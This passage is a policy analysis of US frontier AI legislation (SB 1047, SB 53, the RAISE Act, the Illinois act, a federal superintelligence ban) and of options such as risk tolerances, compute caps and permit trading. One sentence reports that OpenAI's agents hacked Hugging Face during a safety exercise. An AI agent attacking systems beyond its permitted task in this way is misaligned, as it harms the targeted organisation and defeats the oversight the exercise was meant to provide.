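Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies lag on governance because they have not adopted practices that banks and airlines already use, and on risk analysis because the methods may not yet exist. The 2026 survey by Ziosi and colleagues partly supports this. It lists as unsolved how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm, how to combine evidence from tests, incidents and usage, and how to add up risks as different as cyberattacks and discrimination. It also treats as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Companies could already comply with a law that required them to state a tolerance, but proving they had met it would depend on methods that researchers are still working out.

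### Counted incidents and five developers

Counting incidents requires no forecasting because they have already happened, so a state could require the yearly count to fall. But a company can also lower the count by looking for incidents less carefully or by reading the definition of an incident narrowly. The count also depends on how many people use the models, so the target would have to be a rate relative to usage. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies disclose little usage data. Reporting to existing public databases of AI incidents is voluntary.

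Counts of small failures and near misses could improve risk estimates. But the expected number of catastrophes in any year is close to zero, so a record of no catastrophes is very weak evidence about the risk.

An illustrative example shows how weak. Suppose that five developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that their failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

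1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.5%

Suppose the legislature sets a statewide target of 0.2% a year and divides it equally among five developers. Each developer's share, p, must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)^5 = 0.002, which gives about 0.04%. If a sixth developer arrived, each share would fall to about 0.033%.

To check compliance from the record alone, the state would need a run of clean years so long that a developer with a risk of 0.04% would probably have failed by then. For 95% confidence, the chance of such a run must be no more than 5%:

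0.9996^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 7,500 developer-years

Five developers would take 1,500 years to build up that record. A few years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that they were meeting their limits. Even if each developer had a 10% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, 250 times its limit, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five caused one in a given year.

Shared causes would make the independence assumption false. One criminal group might use the same trick against several models, or all five developers might rely on the same flawed safety technique. In the extreme case, where all five fail together or not at all, the statewide risk in the example is 0.1% instead of 0.5%. The state would still need about 1,500 years to confirm a statewide risk of 0.2%, because five developers that always fail together provide only one independent trial a year. The calculation also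 assumes constant risk. Developers keep releasing more capable models, so a clean record with the old ones is poor evidence about the new ones.

### Why risk does not behave like tonnes

If one cement plant emits 1,000 tonnes too many and another 1,000 tonnes fewer, the atmosphere ends up the same. Small probabilities also add up, so the chance of a catastrophe would be about the same if two developers ran risks of 0.06% and 0.02% as if each ran a risk of 0.04%. Risk managers in other fields sometimes accept such trades. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or larger reduction elsewhere.

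A state would find it very hard to run a system like emissions trading for AI risk. Emissions verifiers work to a 5% margin, while an estimate of AI risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer with an optimistic estimate could then sell a reduction in risk that it never made.

The larger difference is that California can measure a year's emissions and compare them with the limit, but it cannot check a statewide risk of 0.2% this way. It can observe only whether a catastrophe happened that year. Neither outcome proves whether developers met the target, since an event with a 0.2% chance will occasionally happen.

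Developers also cannot make up for a missed AI risk target afterwards. A company that falls short under California's emissions cap must surrender extra allowances, which reduces what other companies can emit. After an AI attack that killed 10,000 people, 20 safe years from other developers would lower the average but would not undo the harm. A legal target for AI risk would therefore have to apply to the risk estimate and the safeguards before an attack happens.

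### How other regulators set limits on risk

Regulators in other dangerous industries already set risk limits that are far too low to confirm by counting accidents, and they rely on engineering models and expert judgement to decide whether a design meets them.

| Activity | Limit | Legal role of the number |
|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Guidance on how to meet a safety rule |
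| US rocket launches | One expected casualty per 10,000 launches, from three main hazards combined | Condition of a launch licence |
| UK nuclear plants | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Guidance for the regulator's assessments |
| US nuclear plants | Added risk of accidental death for people living nearby: no more than 0.1% of their existing risk | Policy goal for the regulator |

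The aviation limit equals one catastrophe in about 114,000 years of continuous flight, as Campos and colleagues calculate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need about 1,000 years without a catastrophe to confirm at 95% confidence that it meets the limit, which is not much less time than the five AI developers would need. Engineers instead test the parts and combine their failure rates. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

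The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also adopted safety goals for whole power plants, for a trial period in 1983 and in final form in 1986. One goal is that, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The commission put the risk from other accidents at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allows a risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths, which the 1983 version assessed among people within 50 miles.

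Nobody can observe a risk of 5 in 10 million, so the commission's staff use a proxy that engineers can calculate more easily. The proxy is the chance of an accident that damages the reactor's core, and its benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which a limit on risk would guide the choice of capability thresholds and companies would have to meet those thresholds.

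The nuclear goals are a weaker precedent than the rocket limit because they do not bind the plants. The commission uses them to judge whether it should propose new safety requirements, and it enforces those requirements rather than the goals. The rocket limit is closer to a binding target because an operator must show that it will stay below the limit before it can launch.

AI developers also have less information for calculating risk. A rocket engineer knows how the vehicle breaks up and how many people live under its path. AI developers have to account for human attackers, who, unlike faulty valves, look for ways around safety systems. Methods for AI are improving, and researchers have built nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Ziosi and colleagues. But the models are recent, and regulators have no long record to check them against.

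For now, this favours using a risk number as nuclear regulators do. A legislature could set a tolerable level of risk and require an agency to turn it into tests and safeguard standards, with a margin for error, much as AB 32 required California's air board to turn a statewide emissions limit into rules. Companies would have to meet the standards, and the agency would have to explain publicly why the standards were strict enough.

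Someone would still have to choose the number, and other industries have no common standard to copy. Among the regulators that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The researchers argue that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model, and that regulators have a better claim to make it.

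## Caps, prohibitions and permits for AI development

Legislators can try to stop dangerous releases without setting a numerical limit on risk. The release bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act relied on the word "unreasonable", though neither ban took effect. A state could instead cap something easier to count, such as computing power, electricity or new data centres, though these are less closely connected to catastrophe.

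### California's ban on unreasonable risk

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive modifications of those models. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer could not release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". In that case, the developer also could not use the model internally, except to train it, evaluate it or comply with the law.

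Under the bill, critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model that committed serious crimes with limited human oversight, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

The ban applied only once the developer had a model to release or use. A June 2024 draft, California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), would also have stopped a developer from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained, which would have required predicting the abilities of a model that did not yet exist. By the time of release, the developer would at least have test results, and the final bill required it to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the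 tests.

The bill also required that, before training began, a developer be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The developer had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether a sudden one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model needed the same ability over their customers' machines.

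The bill's shutdown duty would have left the developer, not the state, to decide what level of danger called for a shutdown. If a developer published its model's weights, the duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded, which the developer could not have switched off.

The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If the violation harmed someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that used $1 billion of computing in training, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

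### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It applied strict rules to large, expensive models even when they performed basic functions, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted any California-only approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science", but agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His message did not discuss the release ban or the shutdown duty.

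The point about small models is a better argument for a wider law than for no law, and a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The point about settings fits a program that screens job applicants better than a model that can help design a pathogen, because an attacker needs only access to the model. The bill also allowed for some adaptation, since a state agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year from 2027, taking into account which models had proved likely to cause critical harm.

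His demand for evidence was harder to meet in 2024. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, quote a warning from Anthropic that serious misuse might be only one to three years away. Anthropic had experts working on the question, but its warning was still a forecast.

Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, overstated the gap in the law when he responded that AI companies now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Legal Dive). Kohler and Klaus point out that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. In their view, SB 1047 would have clarified that duty and let the state enforce it before anyone was hurt, whereas negligence law mostly works through lawsuits after harm occurs.

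### The clause that New York removed

The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), contains a shorter ban. It prohibits a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" includes the developer's own use of the model, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance much like California's.

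| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", undefined | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries |
| Damage | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Models derived from larger ones | Fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Distilled from a frontier model, costing over $5 million |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
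| Highest penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of training compute cost, where there is harm or an imminent threat | $10 million and $30 million |

(Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.)

MultiState described the New York ban as depending on the developer's own judgement. The developer would have judged first, but the clause doesn't make that judgement final, so the attorney general could have asked a court to overrule it. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban under "strict liability", which means responsibility without fault. The label partly fits, because a developer could have broken the rule through an honest mistake. But a court would still have had to find the risk unreasonable, which is close to finding the developer at fault.

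Industry groups argued that developers could not foresee every harmful use of a model. The AI Alliance Association also expected companies to withhold advanced models from New York instead of making them safer, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill partly addressed the first objection. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted as the cause only if they were a substantial factor, if the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and if better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The second condition might have protected developers too much, since any particular terrorist attack is improbable and so might not count as a probable consequence.

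The amendments that dropped the ban also removed these limits on causation, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had argued that a ban like the original would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them.

### Why "unreasonable" is not a number

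Neither bill defined an unreasonable risk. In negligence cases, American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a person is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose two developers each run a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, an expected loss of $100,000. The first could remove the risk with a $50,000 filter, while the second would need a $5 million redesign. Under Hand's test, only the first has acted unreasonably, though both impose the same risk on the public. Both would exceed a numerical limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of such a loss.

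Neither bill told courts to use this formula. SB 1047 listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would be useful against a single careless company, but if all the developers cut back on safety together, each would still look normal.

Under California's bill, a state agency would have issued yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The guidance could have included specific test scores or safeguards, but developers would only have had to "consider" it. California's air board, by contrast, can issue binding regulations. Americans for Responsible Innovation would give federal agencies a power closer to the air board's, to set formal standards and enforce them.

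An attorney general who sued before any harm occurred would also have needed to prove that the risk was too high, using estimates that might differ by a factor of a hundred, so the ban would have been hard to enforce except in blatant cases. Unlike the enacted laws, though, it would have let the state act against a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework.

### Tradable permits for running models

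A cap avoids arguments about what is reasonable, and companies could trade permits under it as they do with emissions allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a system for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Each permit, called an "AI Allowance", would let a company use a set amount of power, such as one megawatt. Each year, a governing body would give free allowances to companies above a certain level of computing. Companies could sell or save their allowances, and would face harsh penalties for using more power than their allowances covered.

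Each company would receive

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation. The regulator could raise the assistance factor to reward clean electricity or lower it to punish earlier violations. A workable law would have to set the yearly limit in a unit of total energy, such as megawatt-hours, because a megawatt measures how fast a company uses energy.

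With an invented benchmark of 100 megawatt-hours per 10^24 operations and an assistance factor of 1, a company that performs 10^27 operations a year would receive allowances for 100,000 megawatt-hours. If its computers need only 80 megawatt-hours per 10^24 operations, it would use 80,000 megawatt-hours and could sell the allowances for the other 20,000. A company with the same workload whose computers need 125 would have to buy allowances for another 25,000 megawatt-hours or cut its work by a fifth.

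Bornstein and Bedi leave training out because they fear that capping it would be unrealistic and damage advanced research. They also argue that inference brings in most of the revenue and causes an outsized share of AI's emissions. They estimate that 2.5 billion prompts a day, at 8 × 10^14 operations each, come to about 7 × 10^26 operations a year, comparable to a very large training run.

They offer a short proof that trading reduces computation. In their model, a company's errors shrink in proportion to 1/x^k, where x is the number of operations and k describes how quickly more computing helps. Each operation costs a. The company keeps adding operations until the next one is no longer worth its cost, at

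x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

Once allowances have a market price, every operation also uses up a permit that the company could have sold. If that permit is worth b per operation, the best choice becomes

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is always smaller. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the company's computing falls from 1 unit to 0.5.

The proof is correct for the model, but the model treats each company's allocation as fixed. Under the proposal's allocation formula, a company that computes more receives more allowances, which weakens its reason to cut back. The system also does not cap the total. If every company doubled its output and the benchmark stayed the same, the number of allowances would double too. Massachusetts's highest court found the same flaw in the state's rules for cars.

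Bornstein and Bedi want the system to reduce pollution and let universities and small companies compete. It isn't designed to prevent catastrophes, though they hope that spreading power more widely would also help with safety. A terrorist group might need only a few thousand answers from a capable model, a negligible share of 2.5 billion prompts a day. A limit aimed at catastrophic risk would more naturally apply to training, where developers create the dangerous abilities.

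### A training cap and the problem of efficiency

If a state allowed each developer 10^27 training operations a year, a run of 5 × 10^26 would use half the allowance. The developer could use the rest for another run of the same size or for five runs of 10^26.

However, a yearly total does not limit the size of any one model. A developer could use its full allowance by December, continue the same run in January with the next year's allowance, and finish with a model trained with 2 × 10^27 operations. The law would also need to limit the operations that go into a single model over its lifetime.

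Algorithms also improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same level of ability. If developers become g times as efficient every year, a cap that holds capability constant must follow

cap after t years = 10^27 / g^t

With g = 3, the cap has to fall by two thirds each year. The right schedule depends heavily on g.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
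|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 times | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^24 |

If legislators assume a threefold yearly gain and the real figure is fivefold, developers could after three years train models equivalent to those made with 4.6 times the computing the legislature meant to allow. If the real figure is twofold, the cap would by then be 70% tighter than intended. A cap that assumes a threefold gain also drops below 10^26 operations in the third year. The new models of a developer that obeyed it would then be too small to count as frontier models under the three state laws, so the laws' safety duties would not cover them unless the legislatures lowered that threshold too.

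Measuring g is harder than assuming a value for an example. Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, according to figures that Bornstein and Bedi cite, but that reduction is for running models, not training them, and cleaner electricity lowers emissions even if algorithms don't improve. A regulator could estimate g by tracking how many operations developers need each year to reach the same score on a fixed set of tests. But the cap would then depend on capability tests, with their weaknesses, and would lose much of its simplicity.

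A draft of California's SB 1047 included a test that would have covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final bill instead used thresholds for operations and cost, which a state agency was to revise each year.

A cap might itself speed up the gains in efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find cheaper methods, which let it match leading models at a fraction of the cost. They present this as a reason to encourage efficiency, but the same effect could undermine a legislature's attempt to hold capability down, since a tighter cap gives every developer a stronger reason to get more out of each operation. One case does not show how large the effect would be, and other developers had their own reasons to reduce costs.

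### The federal ban and pause

A bill in Congress would set a hard limit on training compute, at least for a time. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that when Sanders announced the plan earlier that month, he referred to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

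The House bill generally applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could do that much training in about 12 days. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, which would let the department respond to better algorithms without new legislation.

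The bill would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning these systems, or deploying unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. During the pause, 10^25 would therefore work as a cap. Afterwards, companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.

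The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the department is ready, so a later Congress could prolong it by refusing to pay for enough staff. Each postponement under California's climate law, by contrast, lasts at most a year.

The permanent ban relies on a definition instead of a count. It covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. It also restricts systems that could help create such AI. A court would have to decide what counts as "most fields" and how to prove that a system could disempower humanity before any attempt had occurred. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

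Both bills went to committee, and the Los Angeles Times reported in September that they were unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, by Landes, reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms and that Representative Yassamin Ansari urged her party to prioritize the pause and the ban from its first day in control. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills in the new Congress. Landes expects difficulty in the Senate even with a Democratic majority, and doubts that all Democrats would support 20-year sentences. President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight and could veto the bill if it passed.

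### Limits on data centres

Some communities have instead restricted the data centres that house the chips. Landes, citing the technology site Tom's Hardware, reports that roughly 45 local data-centre measures were on the ballot in November 2026 and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters worried mainly about utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Landes warns against reading the results as support for a ban on superintelligence, and the voters' concerns would apply equally to data centres not used for AI.

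*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a proposed national prohibition on building new AI data centres. The document quotes a call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also quotes a call from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

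Local measures probably do little to limit frontier training. About 32,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could reach the hypothetical training cap of 10^27 operations in a year. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.5 kilowatts, the site would need about 48 megawatts and use 0.42 terawatt-hours of electricity that year. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Bornstein and Bedi. A developer that lost one site would need to find only a tiny share of that capacity elsewhere.

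Many such refusals could still raise costs and delay the largest projects, particularly where a developer wants all its chips close together. A broad moratorium would do more, but it would affect hospitals and banks that run ordinary AI programs as well as companies training frontier models. It would also leave existing data centres open, and their owners could replace old chips with faster ones or move computing from inference to training.

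## Which companies, models and sectors the laws reach

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to far fewer companies than a moratorium on data centres would. Whether they cover a company depends on how many operations were used to train its model, whether the company did the training itself, its revenue, and whether the model has a link to the state.

### Counting the operations

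The threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in Executive Order 14110, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of very large models to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The usual approximation, six operations per parameter per token, gives

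6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This is 4% under the threshold, so the model is not yet a frontier model. But the acts also count later training, and each additional token adds 2.4 × 10^12 operations, so the model would reach the threshold after about 1.7 trillion more tokens. If the company fine-tunes it on 2 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.008 × 10^26 operations and it becomes a frontier model.

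The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the company adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. Suppose the company uses a million problems, with 64 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 1.28 trillion tokens. If the company counts only the learning, the original model's total is 9.91 × 10^25 operations, which is under the 10^26 threshold, but counting the writing as well raises it to 1.001 × 10^26, which is over.

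Under the acts, the total includes computing "for" reinforcement learning. This most naturally covers both steps, but the acts don't state that explicitly. They also don't specify whether a developer must count the operations another model used to write the developer's training text.

Many current models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. Using the full parameter count would overestimate the total 18-fold.

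### Who counts as a frontier developer

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. New York's definition is the same. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run.

A startup that downloads another company's frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^23 operations does not become a frontier developer in those two states, because it never used 10^26 operations itself. The Illinois definition probably has the same effect, though it distinguishes less clearly between a company's own computing and the computing already used to develop the model.

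Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report with each new model. The report lists the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, but it contains little about danger. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

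The main penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek the civil penalty for it. In California, its safety staff could still sue if the developer punished them for speaking up.

### The revenue test

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so Google's AI laboratory would still count as large if it were set up as a separate subsidiary. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a carmaker with $20 billion in sales would count as large as soon as it began training a frontier model.

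Investment does not count as revenue, so a startup that raised $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lighter category even if it had the world's most capable model. New York's original bill, which defined large developers by their computing, would have been more likely to cover it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the change to a revenue test narrowed the group of large developers.

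The test also lags behind growth. A company with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

| Company | Duties in all three states | Further duties in some states |
|---|---|---|
| Has not begun training a frontier model | None | None |
| Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Basic transparency reports; incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers (California, Illinois) |
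| Large frontier developer | The duties above, plus a safety framework, published summaries of risk assessments, and regular summaries to the state of risk from internal use | Ownership statement and a share of the regulator's costs (New York, Illinois); anonymous internal reporting channel (California, Illinois); yearly audit (Illinois) |

### The link to the state

New York's act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the New York State Senate's text. A developer can't easily avoid the act by keeping its offices elsewhere, since a company in San Francisco or Paris meets this condition by selling access to a customer in Manhattan. Publishing a model's weights could also meet it, because anyone in New York can then run the model and the clause does not say who has to be operating it.

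California's act has no such territorial clause, and Illinois's has one only for the disclosure statement that large developers must file. Neither act has unlimited reach, however, because courts in both states generally presume that a statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so. The missing clause matters less in California because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. Whether the US Constitution lets a state regulate developers outside its borders is a separate question.

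### Exemptions

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, but only while they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to New York research institutions. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model and offered it to New Yorkers would not be exempt. California and Illinois do not exempt universities, and a large university could have enough revenue from tuition, grants and hospitals to count as a large frontier developer.

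The New York and Illinois acts do not cover government bodies, since both define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation. California's act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. None of the three acts exempts models with openly published weights.

Few universities are likely to spend enough on training for these rules to matter to them soon. In its work on training costs, the research institute Epoch AI assumes that developers use Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and achieve 20–60% of that speed. At 40%, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

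### The companies the laws probably cover

JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies the Illinois act covers. Google, Meta and xAI very likely qualify too. These companies should easily pass the revenue test, especially since their affiliates' revenue counts, but the evidence on computing is weaker because developers rarely publish how much they use.

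Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest known training run in its data. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but labels that figure "Speculative". If the true figure were a third lower, the model would be right at 10^26.

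To find models that might exceed a lower threshold, Epoch AI looked for models whose test scores matched those of models known to be above it. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but a developer with unusually efficient methods could score well with much less computing power.

The list of companies is more reliable than the figure for any one model, because a single qualifying model makes its maker a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a leading company that was just under the threshold in early 2025 has probably crossed it since.

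From 2027, New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The lists will show which companies accept that the laws apply to them, though a company that wrongly believed it was under the threshold would not appear on them.

### How many models will cross the line

Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 training operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its researchers estimated the size of the largest future training runs from chip spending, chip performance per dollar and run length. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed the threshold.

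| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The number rises in every scenario, although the range for 2030 is wide. The forecasting model performed fairly well when the researchers tested it on past data over five years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also projects an increase using a lower threshold, estimating that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

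The projected totals are counts of models, not companies, and a few large developers could produce most of them. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later retrained versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built by further training V3, count as a single model. The state laws require a new transparency report for each substantially modified version, so companies could publish many more reports than the projections suggest.

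### Who is left out

A hospital that uses a chatbot or a software firm that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under these acts. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* expects the law to affect most New York businesses only indirectly, for instance when they check their AI suppliers.

The acts also place no duties on companies for supplying chips, renting out computing power or running data centres. SB 1047 would have covered operators of clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips performing 10^15 each. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. If a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer planned to train one.

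That would have given the state a second source of information. Under the current laws, a developer that does not report crossing the threshold may go unnoticed, because its cloud provider does not have to tell anyone. But cloud companies would have had to monitor many customers who were doing nothing dangerous.

The laws do not cover smaller AI developers that use less than 10^26 operations to train their models. Foreign developers get no special exemption, but a strong foreign model can be well below that threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 is. Even when the laws cover a foreign company, a state may struggle to collect a penalty if the company has no assets in the United States.

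Distilled models are another gap, because the computing used to train the larger original does not appear to count towards the distilled model's total. The first version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered some distilled models, but the amended version does not.

A large developer could keep its largest model private and sell only a distilled version. Its framework would still have to cover internal use of the larger model, but the developer might not have to publish a transparency report for either model unless the distilled one counted as a substantially modified version of the larger one. The developer would have some control over that, because its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. California's whistleblower rules are broader, because they protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models,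 including smaller ones.

The laws also exclude many familiar harms from AI, such as an unfair rejection for a job or a loan, which falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Colorado's AI law, which legislators passed in 2024 and have since rewritten, concerns these "consequential decisions" about individuals. The 2024 version covered education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. It placed duties on both developers and the businesses that used their systems, and it had no compute threshold.

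Under that approach, a landlord's simple program for screening tenants could fall within the law, while a frontier model that helped a terrorist design a pathogen would not, because it made no decision about anyone's housing or job. To address both kinds of harm, a state will probably need both kinds of law.

### Is size a sensible test?

Critics of the compute threshold can point to Grok 4. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspected that it lacked other developers' improvements in training methods. If so, a threshold that counts operations does not account for part of what makes a model capable and possibly dangerous.

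Efficiency gains weaken this threshold over time, just as they would loosen a training cap. Epoch AI cites estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. At those rates, a developer in 2028 would need only between 6.7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations to match a 2025 model trained with 10^26.

A sharp threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A company that planned to use 1.01 × 10^26 operations could cut its training by 2%, barely reduce the model's ability, and avoid the laws entirely. The leading companies would have little reason to do this, since a developer planning a run the size of Grok 4's would have to cut its computing by four fifths. Smaller frontier developers also have lighter duties, so the larger increase in duties comes not at the compute threshold but at $500 million in revenue, where the framework and, in Illinois, the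 yearly audit begin.

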